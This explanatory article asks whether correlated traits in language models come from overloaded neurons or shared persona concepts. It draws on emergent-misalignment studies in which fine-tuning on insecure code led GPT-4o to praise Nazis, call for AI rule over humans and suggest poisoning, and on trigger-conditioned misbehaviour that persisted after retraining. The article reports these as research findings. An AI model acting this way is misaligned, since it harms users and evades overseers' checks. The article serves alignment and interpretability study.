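# Why Traits Move Together Inside a Neural Network: Overloaded Neurons or Shared Concepts

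## Correlated traits and the two explanations for them

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers describe its behaviour in terms of traits, which are stable tendencies, such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), that they measure from its outputs. Training that changes one trait often changes others too, including some that the developers did not intend to change. One explanation is that the network has limited room and stores unrelated things in the same neurons, so changing one also affects the others. The other explanation is that the traits depend on something they share inside the network, such as a representation of a malicious character.

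In the standard example, from February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues took GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind most versions of ChatGPT, and trained it further on 6,000 coding exchanges. In each exchange, a user asked for something routine, like a function that copies a file, and the assistant answered with code that contained an unlabelled security hole. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the resulting model praised Nazis, called for AI to rule over humans, and suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who was fed up with their husband. It gave clearly misaligned answers, meaning answers at odds with human values, 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never answered this way. Betley and colleagues used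 the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad data.

Extra training alone does not cause the misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which summarises the original experiments, training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a class. The amount of data also matters. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports little misalignment in models trained on only 500 unique examples.

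Other groups have since found the effect with other models and training data, though not in every model tested. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced it with insecure code and found a stronger effect with wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores dropped in all four models tested, two GPT and two Qwen, after training on insecure code. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which replicated the GPT-4o result, also cites an earlier study that found a rate of 0% in Qwen3-32B. Any explanation has to allow for models in which the traits don't move together.

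### The parts of the network and the tools

GPT-4o and its relatives are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, which is how earlier layers affect later ones.

Some of the layers are MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, and a neuron is one hidden unit of such a layer. It reads the residual stream and computes a single number, its activation. The neuron then adds that number times one fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). What it adds can therefore vary in size but always lies along the same line.

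A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents and uses, such as the text being in French or the speaker lying. The term is hard to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and settled loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The feature direction is the vector along which the network represents the feature. If features 1 and 2 have strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ and directions $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activations contain the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. In a well-known example from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

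Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite ways. When the cosine similarity between two feature directions is 0.1, a measurement along one includes a tenth of the activity along the other. This unwanted contribution is called interference.

Pre-training is the first and far larger round of a model's training, on general text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a small, specialised dataset, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. At rank 32, the correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes about 262,000 numbers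 instead of 16.8 million, and it can alter that matrix's output along at most 32 directions. This limit cannot be the only reason traits move together, because in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* alignment fell both in the Qwen models, which had LoRA, and in the GPT models, which had full-weight fine-tuning.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called an SAE latent. The SAE that Wang and colleagues trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o has 2.1 million latents. A latent is only a candidate feature until further work shows that the original network uses it.

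Part of that work is steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and watching how its behaviour changes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a famous case in which researchers set a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Steering results need some care, because a direction's meaning can change with the strength of the steering. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths.

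Ablation is the opposite of steering. The researcher removes a neuron, a direction or a larger component, often by setting it to zero, to see what depends on it rather than what it can cause. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually required changing many of them.

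Researchers also need a vector for the trait itself. They usually take the model's average activations when it shows the trait and subtract the average when it does not. The resulting trait direction may contain several features. If a model's malicious answers are also ruder and shorter than its kind ones, the "malice" vector will include rudeness and brevity too. Two trait directions can therefore look alike just because both contain the same incidental feature.

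### Overloading and the shared concept

According to the overloading explanation, insecure coding and malice are separate features that move together because they share neurons, and neither is used to compute the other. This explanation has two forms, which people often confuse.

In one explanation, traits move together because they share a neuron. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, so if fine-tuning strengthens it for one of them, its responses to the others strengthen too. This explanation depends on those things actually being unrelated. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a neuron that began as a detector for the letters "iy", grew to cover "diy", and ended up covering "do it yourself" as well. An observer who saw only the end state might call that a random mixture, but each meaning is connected to the next. A neuron whose meanings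 are related in this way would be poor evidence for overloading, even if all of them moved at once.

In the other form, each feature has its own direction in the residual stream, but the directions overlap. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are almost perpendicular, and a network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. Fine-tuning that pushes the activations along the insecure-code direction would also push them slightly along every direction that overlaps with it, and malice might be one of those.

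Either form of overloading can occur without the other. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, $x$ and $y$. A natural way to do this is to subtract $(x-y)^2/4$ from $(x+y)^2/4$. The neurons then respond to both inputs and look polysemantic, even though two dimensions are enough for two features. Conversely, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even if we had a perfect list of features, those features would still have to communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. A survey that found that every neuron responds to only one feature would therefore be evidence against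 overloaded neurons, but little evidence about whether directions overlap.

The shared-concept explanation holds that both traits depend on one internal variable that the network itself uses. For emergent misalignment, the usual candidate is a persona, a representation of a kind of character. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) calls this a leading account, in which the model acquires directions for misaligned personas during pre-training and fine-tuning on bad data amplifies them. On this view, the model has already read a great deal of text by and about villains, and strengthening the villain persona is an easy way to make unflagged security holes more likely. The insecure code doesn't teach the model anything about antifreeze. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests a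 similar rule of thumb, which is to ask what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

Elhage and colleagues propose that a real network is in effect a noisy simulation of a much larger one that has the same features but no interference between them. If that larger network could be fine-tuned on insecure code, it would write bad code but stay pleasant if overloading is the right explanation, and would also turn malicious if the shared concept is. A given pair of traits could owe part of its correlation to each cause.

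The apparent relatedness of the traits that appear with insecure code is weaker evidence for shared concepts than it seems. A crowded network might also place related features close together, and leakage would then follow meaning too. Quanta Magazine reports that in the original experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model than GPT-4o, showed the effect at lower rates, and the scaled-down GPT-4o mini did not show it at all unless the questioner specifically asked for code. If lack of room were the cause, one would naively expect smaller models to show the effect more. But these models differ in more than size, so this is only a hint against crowding.

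### Two other ways for traits to rise together

Before choosing between the two explanations, researchers have to rule out two duller ones.

The training data may have paired the traits even if the network stores them separately. The insecure-code data, for example, trains a model both to write vulnerable code and to keep quiet about it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found in its replication that the largest rise after fine-tuning was on a measure of deception, at 23.1 percentage points, compared with 13.4 on a general alignment benchmark. Some of the rise in deception may come directly from practice in concealment rather than from spillover from another trait.

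Pairing in the training data can also tie a behaviour to an unrelated cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if they contained fish or seafood. With poisonous recipes making up 20% of the mix, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for boredom on a road trip. Fish and malice have no obvious concept in common, and the model linked them because the data paired them. Pairing doesn't explain the whole result, though, since the misaligned answers went well beyond poisoned food. If two traits are merely paired and stored separately, steering one should leave the other unchanged, which interventions can test.

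The other mundane possibility is that the scores are correlated but the traits are not. In most of this work, a second language model grades the answers, and it may also mark a rude or strange answer as malicious. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* gives a borderline example. The replicated model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and its answer was to make kindness mandatory and build a network of empathy centres. That answer is hardly malicious, although GPT-4o would never have produced it.

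Wang and colleagues took precautions against such errors. Their grader is stricter than the original and doesn't count a mere wish for more power as misalignment. They also read samples of the high-scoring answers by hand to confirm that most were true positives. Hand-checking catches false alarms, but it doesn't show that the grades for two traits are independent. Tests with fixed answers help more. Dubiński and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 47.4%, lower than the unmodified GPT-4o's, for the original study's misaligned models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In multiple-choice form, the test gives a judge no tone to react to, so at least some of the spread is in the model and not in the grading.

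### What hangs on the answer

If overlapping features cause traits to move together, engineers may be able to reduce the overlap. A wider network has more dimensions to spread its features over, and Linsefors notes that a big enough network doesn't need this kind of compression. Someone steering a model might also get a cleaner direction by working out which part of a vector points toward malice, subtracting it, and steering with what is left.

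Making the network wider would not separate traits that share a concept, because their connection comes from what the network computes, not from how tightly it packs features together. Developers would have to change the concept or control its use, and there is some evidence that they can. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, shows that a model can learn the narrow bad behaviour without the broad one, but only with an extra training penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The general solution has lower loss (training error) and is more robust to perturbations, which would explain why ordinary fine-tuning produces it. *Geometric structure of emergent misalignment* describes another method, concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes misalignment directions during training and cut emergent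 misalignment tenfold while preserving performance on the task. That result is consistent with both explanations, since blocking the malice direction would stop an accidental leak just as well.

Retraining on good data can reduce misalignment but may not remove it completely. OpenAI brought a model misaligned by insecure code back to 0% misalignment with only 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, and found that the models could pass the standard questions and still turn malicious when a prompt contained code-related cues.

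What developers should monitor also depends on which explanation is right. If the traits share a concept, developers can monitor that one concept, and Wang and colleagues propose using their persona latent as an early warning during training. If the overlap is accidental, each new dataset could unintentionally change a different set of traits, and developers would have to test for all of them.

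## What theory and toy networks predict

Nobody has a complete list of the features in GPT-4o, so nobody can check directly whether its directions for insecure coding and malice overlap by accident. In a toy network, researchers choose the features and how often they occur together, and can calculate every overlap from the weights. They can use such a network to learn what crowding looks like and then look for the same signs in real models, although the toy network can't show that crowding causes emergent misalignment.

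### The toy autoencoder

The standard example comes from Elhage and colleagues. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. Theirs takes the values of $n$ features, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and compresses them into a vector with only $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$. The compressed vector is the sum of the feature directions $W_i$, each multiplied by the value of its feature. To restore feature $i$, the network takes the dot product of this vector with $W_i$ and adds a constant $b_i$, called the bias. It then applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is

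$$x_i' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal, which is the feature's own value times the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference from the other active features.

Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, a number that the researchers set. They also generate the inputs. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

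### Why sparsity makes packing worthwhile

Without the ReLU, a network with $m$ dimensions never benefits from representing more than $m$ features, because the interference adds more error than the extra features remove. Its best option is to keep the $m$ most important features and drop the rest.

The ReLU changes this when features are sparse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. A network could store the first feature perfectly and always answer 0 for the second, for an expected error of $p$. Or it could give the features the directions $+1$ and $-1$, so that the compressed value is $x_1 - x_2$. A positive value then means the first feature is active, and a negative value means the second is. If both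 are active, they cancel out and the network misses both. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Packing both features into the one dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.01$, the error is one fiftieth as large.

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in networks they trained. One set of networks had two dimensions for five features of different importance. When trained on dense data, a network represented the two most important features at right angles and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a related model in which the most important features get a dimension each, less important ones share, and the least important are not represented. If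 malice matters a lot for predicting what a character will say next, it should be among the last features to share a dimension.

These arrangements also affect the sign of a leak. When only one feature is active, negative interference does no harm, because the ReLU turns negative readings into zeros. Training therefore tends to put crowded features in opposing directions, so that a push along one lowers the reading of the other. In a regular pentagon, each feature has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two features across from it, so raising one feature raises its neighbours a little and lowers the other two a lot. If insecure coding and malice were an accidental pair of this kind, fine-tuning on insecure code should make some models less malicious. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such regular shapes are partly peculiar to their toy model, so the exact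 angles matter less than the prediction that accidental leaks should go in both directions.

Leaks should also be small in a space with more dimensions. Shi and colleagues note that when feature directions are spread about evenly over $m$ dimensions, the average squared cosine between them is $1/m$. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine would have a magnitude of about 0.016, so pushing on one feature would change another's reading by about 1.6% as much as its own. Accidental crowding should therefore produce many faint leaks, some positive and some negative. It would not be enough to explain a strong leak from one trait into a particular other trait.

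Faint leaks can still affect behaviour. Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with small input changes chosen to do the most damage, and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They also trained a network to compute the absolute values of more features than it had neurons to handle separately. In one arrangement they traced, a neuron excited an unrelated output and a second neuron cancelled the unwanted effect. Fine-tuning that strengthened only the first neuron would leave some of that effect uncancelled. This is a more plausible route to large side effects than a fixed overlap of 1.6%. The gradients that drive fine-tuning could also spill over between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider interference in the weights a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole, not just its behaviour on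 single examples.

### Features that occur together

The features in those experiments were independent of each other, unlike traits in real text, where a character who lies is more likely than average to steal. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks on features that were always active or inactive together, though their values varied independently.

When a toy network had enough dimensions, training put correlated features at right angles. With two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap was between the sets. This makes sense because interference does the most harm between features that are active at the same time. Anticorrelated features, which are never active together, pointed in opposite directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) uses the term "incidental interference" for overlap between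 features that rarely or never occur together, and distinguishes it from structural interference.

The pattern reversed when there was less room. With three correlated pairs in only two dimensions, the members of each pair lay side by side. When the features were also active more often, the pairs merged, so the network stored only the combination $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and lost the difference between $a$ and $b$. No pairs merged when the features were active at most about 5% of the time, and all three merged when they were active 25% to 50% of the time.

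Merging makes the two explanations for correlated traits harder to tell apart. A network that has merged two features for lack of room no longer has separate values for them, so any later computation that uses one also uses the other. The two features are effectively a shared variable. Evidence that two traits share a variable therefore would not rule out that crowding helped create it.

### Neurons that become polysemantic by chance

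A neuron can be polysemantic without any crowding, as in the small network that multiplies two numbers. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) describes another way this can happen, in which neurons end up with several features by chance even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Its toy network resembles the one above, but has at least as many neurons as features and a penalty that favours few active neurons. The weights are random before training, so each feature is slightly better aligned with one neuron than with the others. Training increases this difference until only that neuron represents the feature.

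In a network with $m$ neurons, two features have a $1/m$ chance of starting with the same best neuron. If both features push the neuron in the same direction, they interfere, and training removes at least one of them from the neuron. But if one feature uses positive values of the neuron and the other uses negative values, the ReLU removes the interference and both can stay. With $n$ features there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and the features have opposite signs in half of the collisions, so about $n^2/(4m)$ neurons should end up with two features. *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on this work, tested the formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts fitted it fairly well. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the smallest network and 4 for the largest, which has sixteen times as many neurons as features. Making such collisions rare would take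 roughly $n^2$ neurons, or about 65,000 for 256 features.

If traits move together because of chance collisions, a moderately wider network may not separate them. A correlation that survives a doubling of width is therefore weaker evidence for a shared concept than it first seems. Retraining from a different random start should be more informative, since it would produce different collisions. The report also suggests repairing an overloaded neuron by duplicating it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature.

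The main weakness of this toy model is that it was trained on only one feature at a time, so it was never penalized for confusing two. A commenter on the report predicted that the effect would shrink greatly, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They left open how much of the polysemanticity in real networks arises this way. The amount of polysemanticity in real networks is also in dispute, partly because some neurons that seem to combine two concepts are responding to one word form with two meanings, according to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026).

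### When interference helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference, which has been harmful in the cases so far, can be useful when features occur together in realistic ways.

They kept the autoencoder but replaced the synthetic features with words. Each of the 10,000 features stands for one common word, and its value is 1 if the word appears in a passage of Wikipedia text and 0 if it doesn't. Such a list is called a bag of words because it ignores the order and number of appearances. They trained the autoencoder on about 1.6 million passages, each covering 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The true features are known, as in other toy models, but they occur together as often as the words do in real text.

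Interference can help, for example, when two words always appear together and the network has one dimension. If both words have the direction $1/\sqrt{2}$, the reading for the first word is $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$, which is just $x_1$ because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Half of this correct answer comes from the first word's own signal and half from interference by the second.

Prieto and colleagues use this to distinguish two kinds of superposition. In linear superposition, the directions overlap but a linear decoder (one without a ReLU) can still recover the features accurately. Non-linear superposition requires a non-linear decoder. The earlier pair with directions $+1$ and $-1$ is non-linear, since the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. The two words that always appear together are in linear superposition.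 A linear decoder can recover every feature perfectly if the feature values vary along no more than $m$ independent patterns. Real text only comes close to this, because a few patterns, such as topics, explain much but not all of the variation in which words appear. The remaining interference is noise, which the ReLU and bias have to filter out.

Using helpful interference also takes smaller weights than filtering interference out. To store $d$ features and filter out the interference, a network needs directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about $d$. The linear solution needs a total of only $m$. In the two-word example the total is 1 instead of 2, and with 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions it is 1,000 instead of 10,000. Developers commonly train with weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the linear solution. A bottleneck with $m$ much smaller than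 $d$ also favours it.

The experiments are consistent with this. Given 12 artificial features correlated in a ring, like months of the year, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and perpendicular to one another when it had twelve. On the Wikipedia data, a network with 200 dimensions grouped words into clusters by meaning, such as sports and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay.

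Interference from related words can make a word's reading more accurate. "Christmas" on its own produces a reading of only 0.2, when the correct value is 1. In 81% of the test passages that contain it, interference from words like "December" brings the reading closer to 1. Words related to the Beatles depend on context even more. They produce almost no reading in isolation, but in context the network explains more than half of their variance. If the context suggests the Beatles but the name is absent, the ReLU and the negative bias suppress the false positive.

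Only some words are stored this way. In a network with 800 dimensions, and with half the variance as the threshold, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. Widening the network also affects some groups of words before others. As the network got wider, the months became nearly perpendicular to each other while the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered structure.

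This is a middle case between accidental overlap and a shared concept. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" reflects how often the words occur together. But the researchers never gave the network a feature for winter, and the decoder restores each word separately, so no later step uses "winter" as a unit. Pushing the activations toward "December" still raises the reading for "Christmas". Similarly, if text about sabotage also tends to contain cruelty, a language model's directions for the two could overlap, and pushing toward one would raise the other. Traits with related meanings would then rise together even if the model had no representation of a malicious character.

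Meaningful arrangement is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Even words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance formed sensible clusters. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the network placing a rare word near the words it usually appears with before it has the capacity to represent the word itself. By the same reasoning, a direction labelled "malice" might sit in a plausible place but carry little information about malice in particular.

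Prieto and colleagues also built a network whose geometry does not come from co-occurrence. They trained it to give the compass direction from one large American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so nearby cities did not appear together more often than distant ones. The network learned the cities' coordinates anyway, because it could solve the task by subtracting them. When the researchers kept only the part of the representation that held the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed that part, accuracy fell to 22%. These tests showed that the network's answers depend on the coordinates, which the map-like layout alone could not establish, so the coordinates are a small, clear example of a shared variable.

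It is unclear how far the word results carry over to language models. The researchers found similar clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had already appeared, a task close to the original one. They also do not fully explain when helpful interference outweighs filtering.

### What two overlapping directions can and cannot tell

Suppose two trait directions of length 1, $u$ and $v$, have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Steering the model by 2 along $u$ raises the reading along $v$ by $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, so the first trait appears to have leaked into the second.

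But the same two vectors can also be written in terms of three perpendicular vectors of length 1, a common part $c$ and private parts $a$ and $b$:

$$u = \sqrt{0.3}\,c + \sqrt{0.7}\,a, \qquad v = \sqrt{0.3}\,c + \sqrt{0.7}\,b.$$

Both still have length 1, because $0.3 + 0.7 = 1$, and their cosine is still $\sqrt{0.3} \times \sqrt{0.3} = 0.3$. A push of 2 along $u$ now consists of 1.10 along $c$ and 1.67 along $a$. Only the part along $c$ affects the reading along $v$, adding $0.55 \times 1.10 = 0.6$. This is the same number as before, but now the push appears to have raised something that both traits contain.

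This rewriting works for any two directions with a positive cosine. In a space with thousands of dimensions, infinitely many choices of $c$ fit. The researcher could also drop $c$ and write $v$ as 0.3 times $u$ plus 0.95 times a vector perpendicular to $u$, as if the second trait contained a little of the first. Geometry alone therefore cannot show whether a shared variable exists. $c$ is a shared variable only if the model sets it on ordinary inputs and later layers compute with it.

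Readings along the two directions can't show whether the traits occur together either. If the traits are separate features whose strengths vary independently and by equal amounts, the readings along $u$ and $v$ will still have a correlation of about 0.55 because the directions overlap. Researchers need to identify the traits in some other way, such as by having people label the text.

An intervention can better distinguish accidental overlap from a shared concept if the researcher measures behaviour as well as readings. Subtracting $0.3v$ from $u$ leaves a vector perpendicular to $v$ with 95% of $u$'s length. If the overlap was accidental, steering with this vector should produce the first trait almost as strongly as before and leave the second unchanged. If later layers respond to $c$, the second trait may still rise, because the new vector contains 0.38 of $c$. The reading along $v$ stays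 at zero only because a negative amount of $b$ cancels the contribution of $c$.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

Retraining from a new random seed is a good test for accidental overlaps between features, but it cannot identify a shared variable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares toy networks that differed only in their seeds, with ten for each condition. The researchers listed the cosines between all pairs of features in each network, then correlated the lists across networks. The average correlation between two lists was 0.17 to 0.18 when the features were independent, 0.25 to 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 when the correlations extended across the whole set. Elhage and colleagues had anticipated this problem, noting that comparisons between networks would reveal polysemantic neurons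 only if the groupings of features were random. Two models trained on similar text could therefore have the same overlaps even if the overlapping features share no concept.

A sharper test is to keep the training code much the same and change the reason it is insecure. In one version, a user requests insecure code for a class; in the other, the insecure code is slipped in without warning. If the code itself activates a direction that happens to overlap with malice, the innocent reason should make little difference to the spillover. The reason should matter a great deal if the spillover depends on a representation of a malicious character. If the overlap reflects which concepts tend to occur together, the effect should be somewhere between the two, because the word "class" also tends to occur with particular concepts.

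The table gives the tendencies to expect from accidental overlap, from overlap that mirrors co-occurrence, and from a shared variable.

| Test | Accidental overlap | Overlap that mirrors co-occurrence | Shared variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural co-activation | The traits rarely appear together in ordinary text | The traits often appear together | The traits tend to appear together when the variable is active |
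| Network width | Leaks shrink in wider networks, though chance collisions in neurons can persist | Leaks shrink at different widths for different traits, and weight decay can preserve them | The traits still move together in wider networks |
| Retraining from a new seed | Different traits move together | Mostly the same traits move together | The same traits move together |
| Whether the traits make sense as a set | The set is an odd mixture, and some traits fall while others rise | The traits belong to topics that share a context | One description, such as a kind of character, fits the set |
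| Sensitivity to the meaning of the data | An innocent reason for the same behaviour changes little | An innocent reason matters as far as it changes the usual context | An innocent reason can remove the spillover |
| Selective ablation | Removing the overlap stops the leak, and both traits still work | Removing the overlap stops the leak but makes both traits harder to recognise from context | Removing the variable weakens both traits |

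## Surveys of single neurons

The most literal version of the overloading explanation is that some of the individual neurons that help a model write insecure code also do unrelated work that affects its character. Researchers can test this more directly than overlap between feature directions, because they have a complete list of a model's neurons and can look at what activates each one and what it adds to the residual stream. Early surveys seemed to find neurons with many unrelated jobs. In October and November 2026, three reports argued that most neurons have one job or a few related ones, but other researchers have disputed how much those reports show.

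### Early evidence for overloaded neurons

The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Cammarata recounts that in 2020 he, Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit (a group of neurons and the connections between them) in which a car detector appeared to spread its signal into a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition. They thought the network had too few neurons to give "car" its own at that stage, so it stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

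Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) rated neurons in a one-layer transformer for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did. In the same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to write explanations of neurons. They found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

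These scores are weaker evidence for overloading than they look, because a rater who can't find a pattern gives a 0 whether the neuron has no pattern or has one that is hard to see. Still, partly because of these scores, much of the field stopped studying neurons directly and began training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the original network. Its SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features and revealed curve detectors that nobody had noticed by looking at individual neurons. The extra curve detectors suggest that examining neurons individually misses some of what a layer represents. The splitting is harder to interpret, since a large enough SAE can also divide a neuron that represents one broad concept into several narrower features.

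### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that he and his colleagues had misread both examples. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to cat faces and car fronts, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). In the circuit, no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stored the car. Storing the car there would be useless if the network never retrieved it, so Cammarata now considers the circuit ordinary generalization. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

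That left the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons had been easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. When he trained a version with later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is his best evidence against crowding, because a network that mixed unrelated things for lack of neurons should still mix them if it has no more neurons than before.

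He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories but did not combine unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If language models behave the same way, a shortage of neurons could still make traits move together, but mainly related ones. A small model might have one neuron for harmful intentions where a larger model has separate neurons for sabotage and cruelty. The small model would then have a shared concept because it had too few neurons to separate the two, as with the merged features in toy networks.

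For language models, Cammarata gives a rough estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts "neuron poles" rather than neurons. A neuron in this kind of model can have a positive or negative activation, which adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it, and each sign is one pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training, as the "iy" neuron did when it came to cover "do it yourself".

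Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately misses one kind of overloading. In the toy networks that became polysemantic by chance, one neuron could represent two unrelated features, one with its positive values and the other with its negative values. A count by poles would record each pole as representing a single feature. But both features depend on the same output vector, so fine-tuning that changes the vector for one also changes it for the other.

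*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that some researchers were unimpressed with the essay as a whole. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are less contradictory than they sound, because someone can know that a neuron responds to the Titanic without knowing how the model uses that neuron to write a sentence.

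### Removing the weak activations

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more measurements. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, many of the MLP layers' neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. A dense model instead runs all its neurons on every token.

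They first tested how many neuron activations the model needs. For each token, they kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A neuron's strong activations therefore account for most of its effect on the model's predictions, so someone who wants to know what the neuron does can concentrate on them.

This result doesn't show how many functions a neuron has. On average, an expert neuron is among the strongest on about 7.8% of the tokens that its expert processes. A neuron could have 78 unrelated functions, each used on one token in a thousand, and still be active on no more than 7.8% of those tokens.

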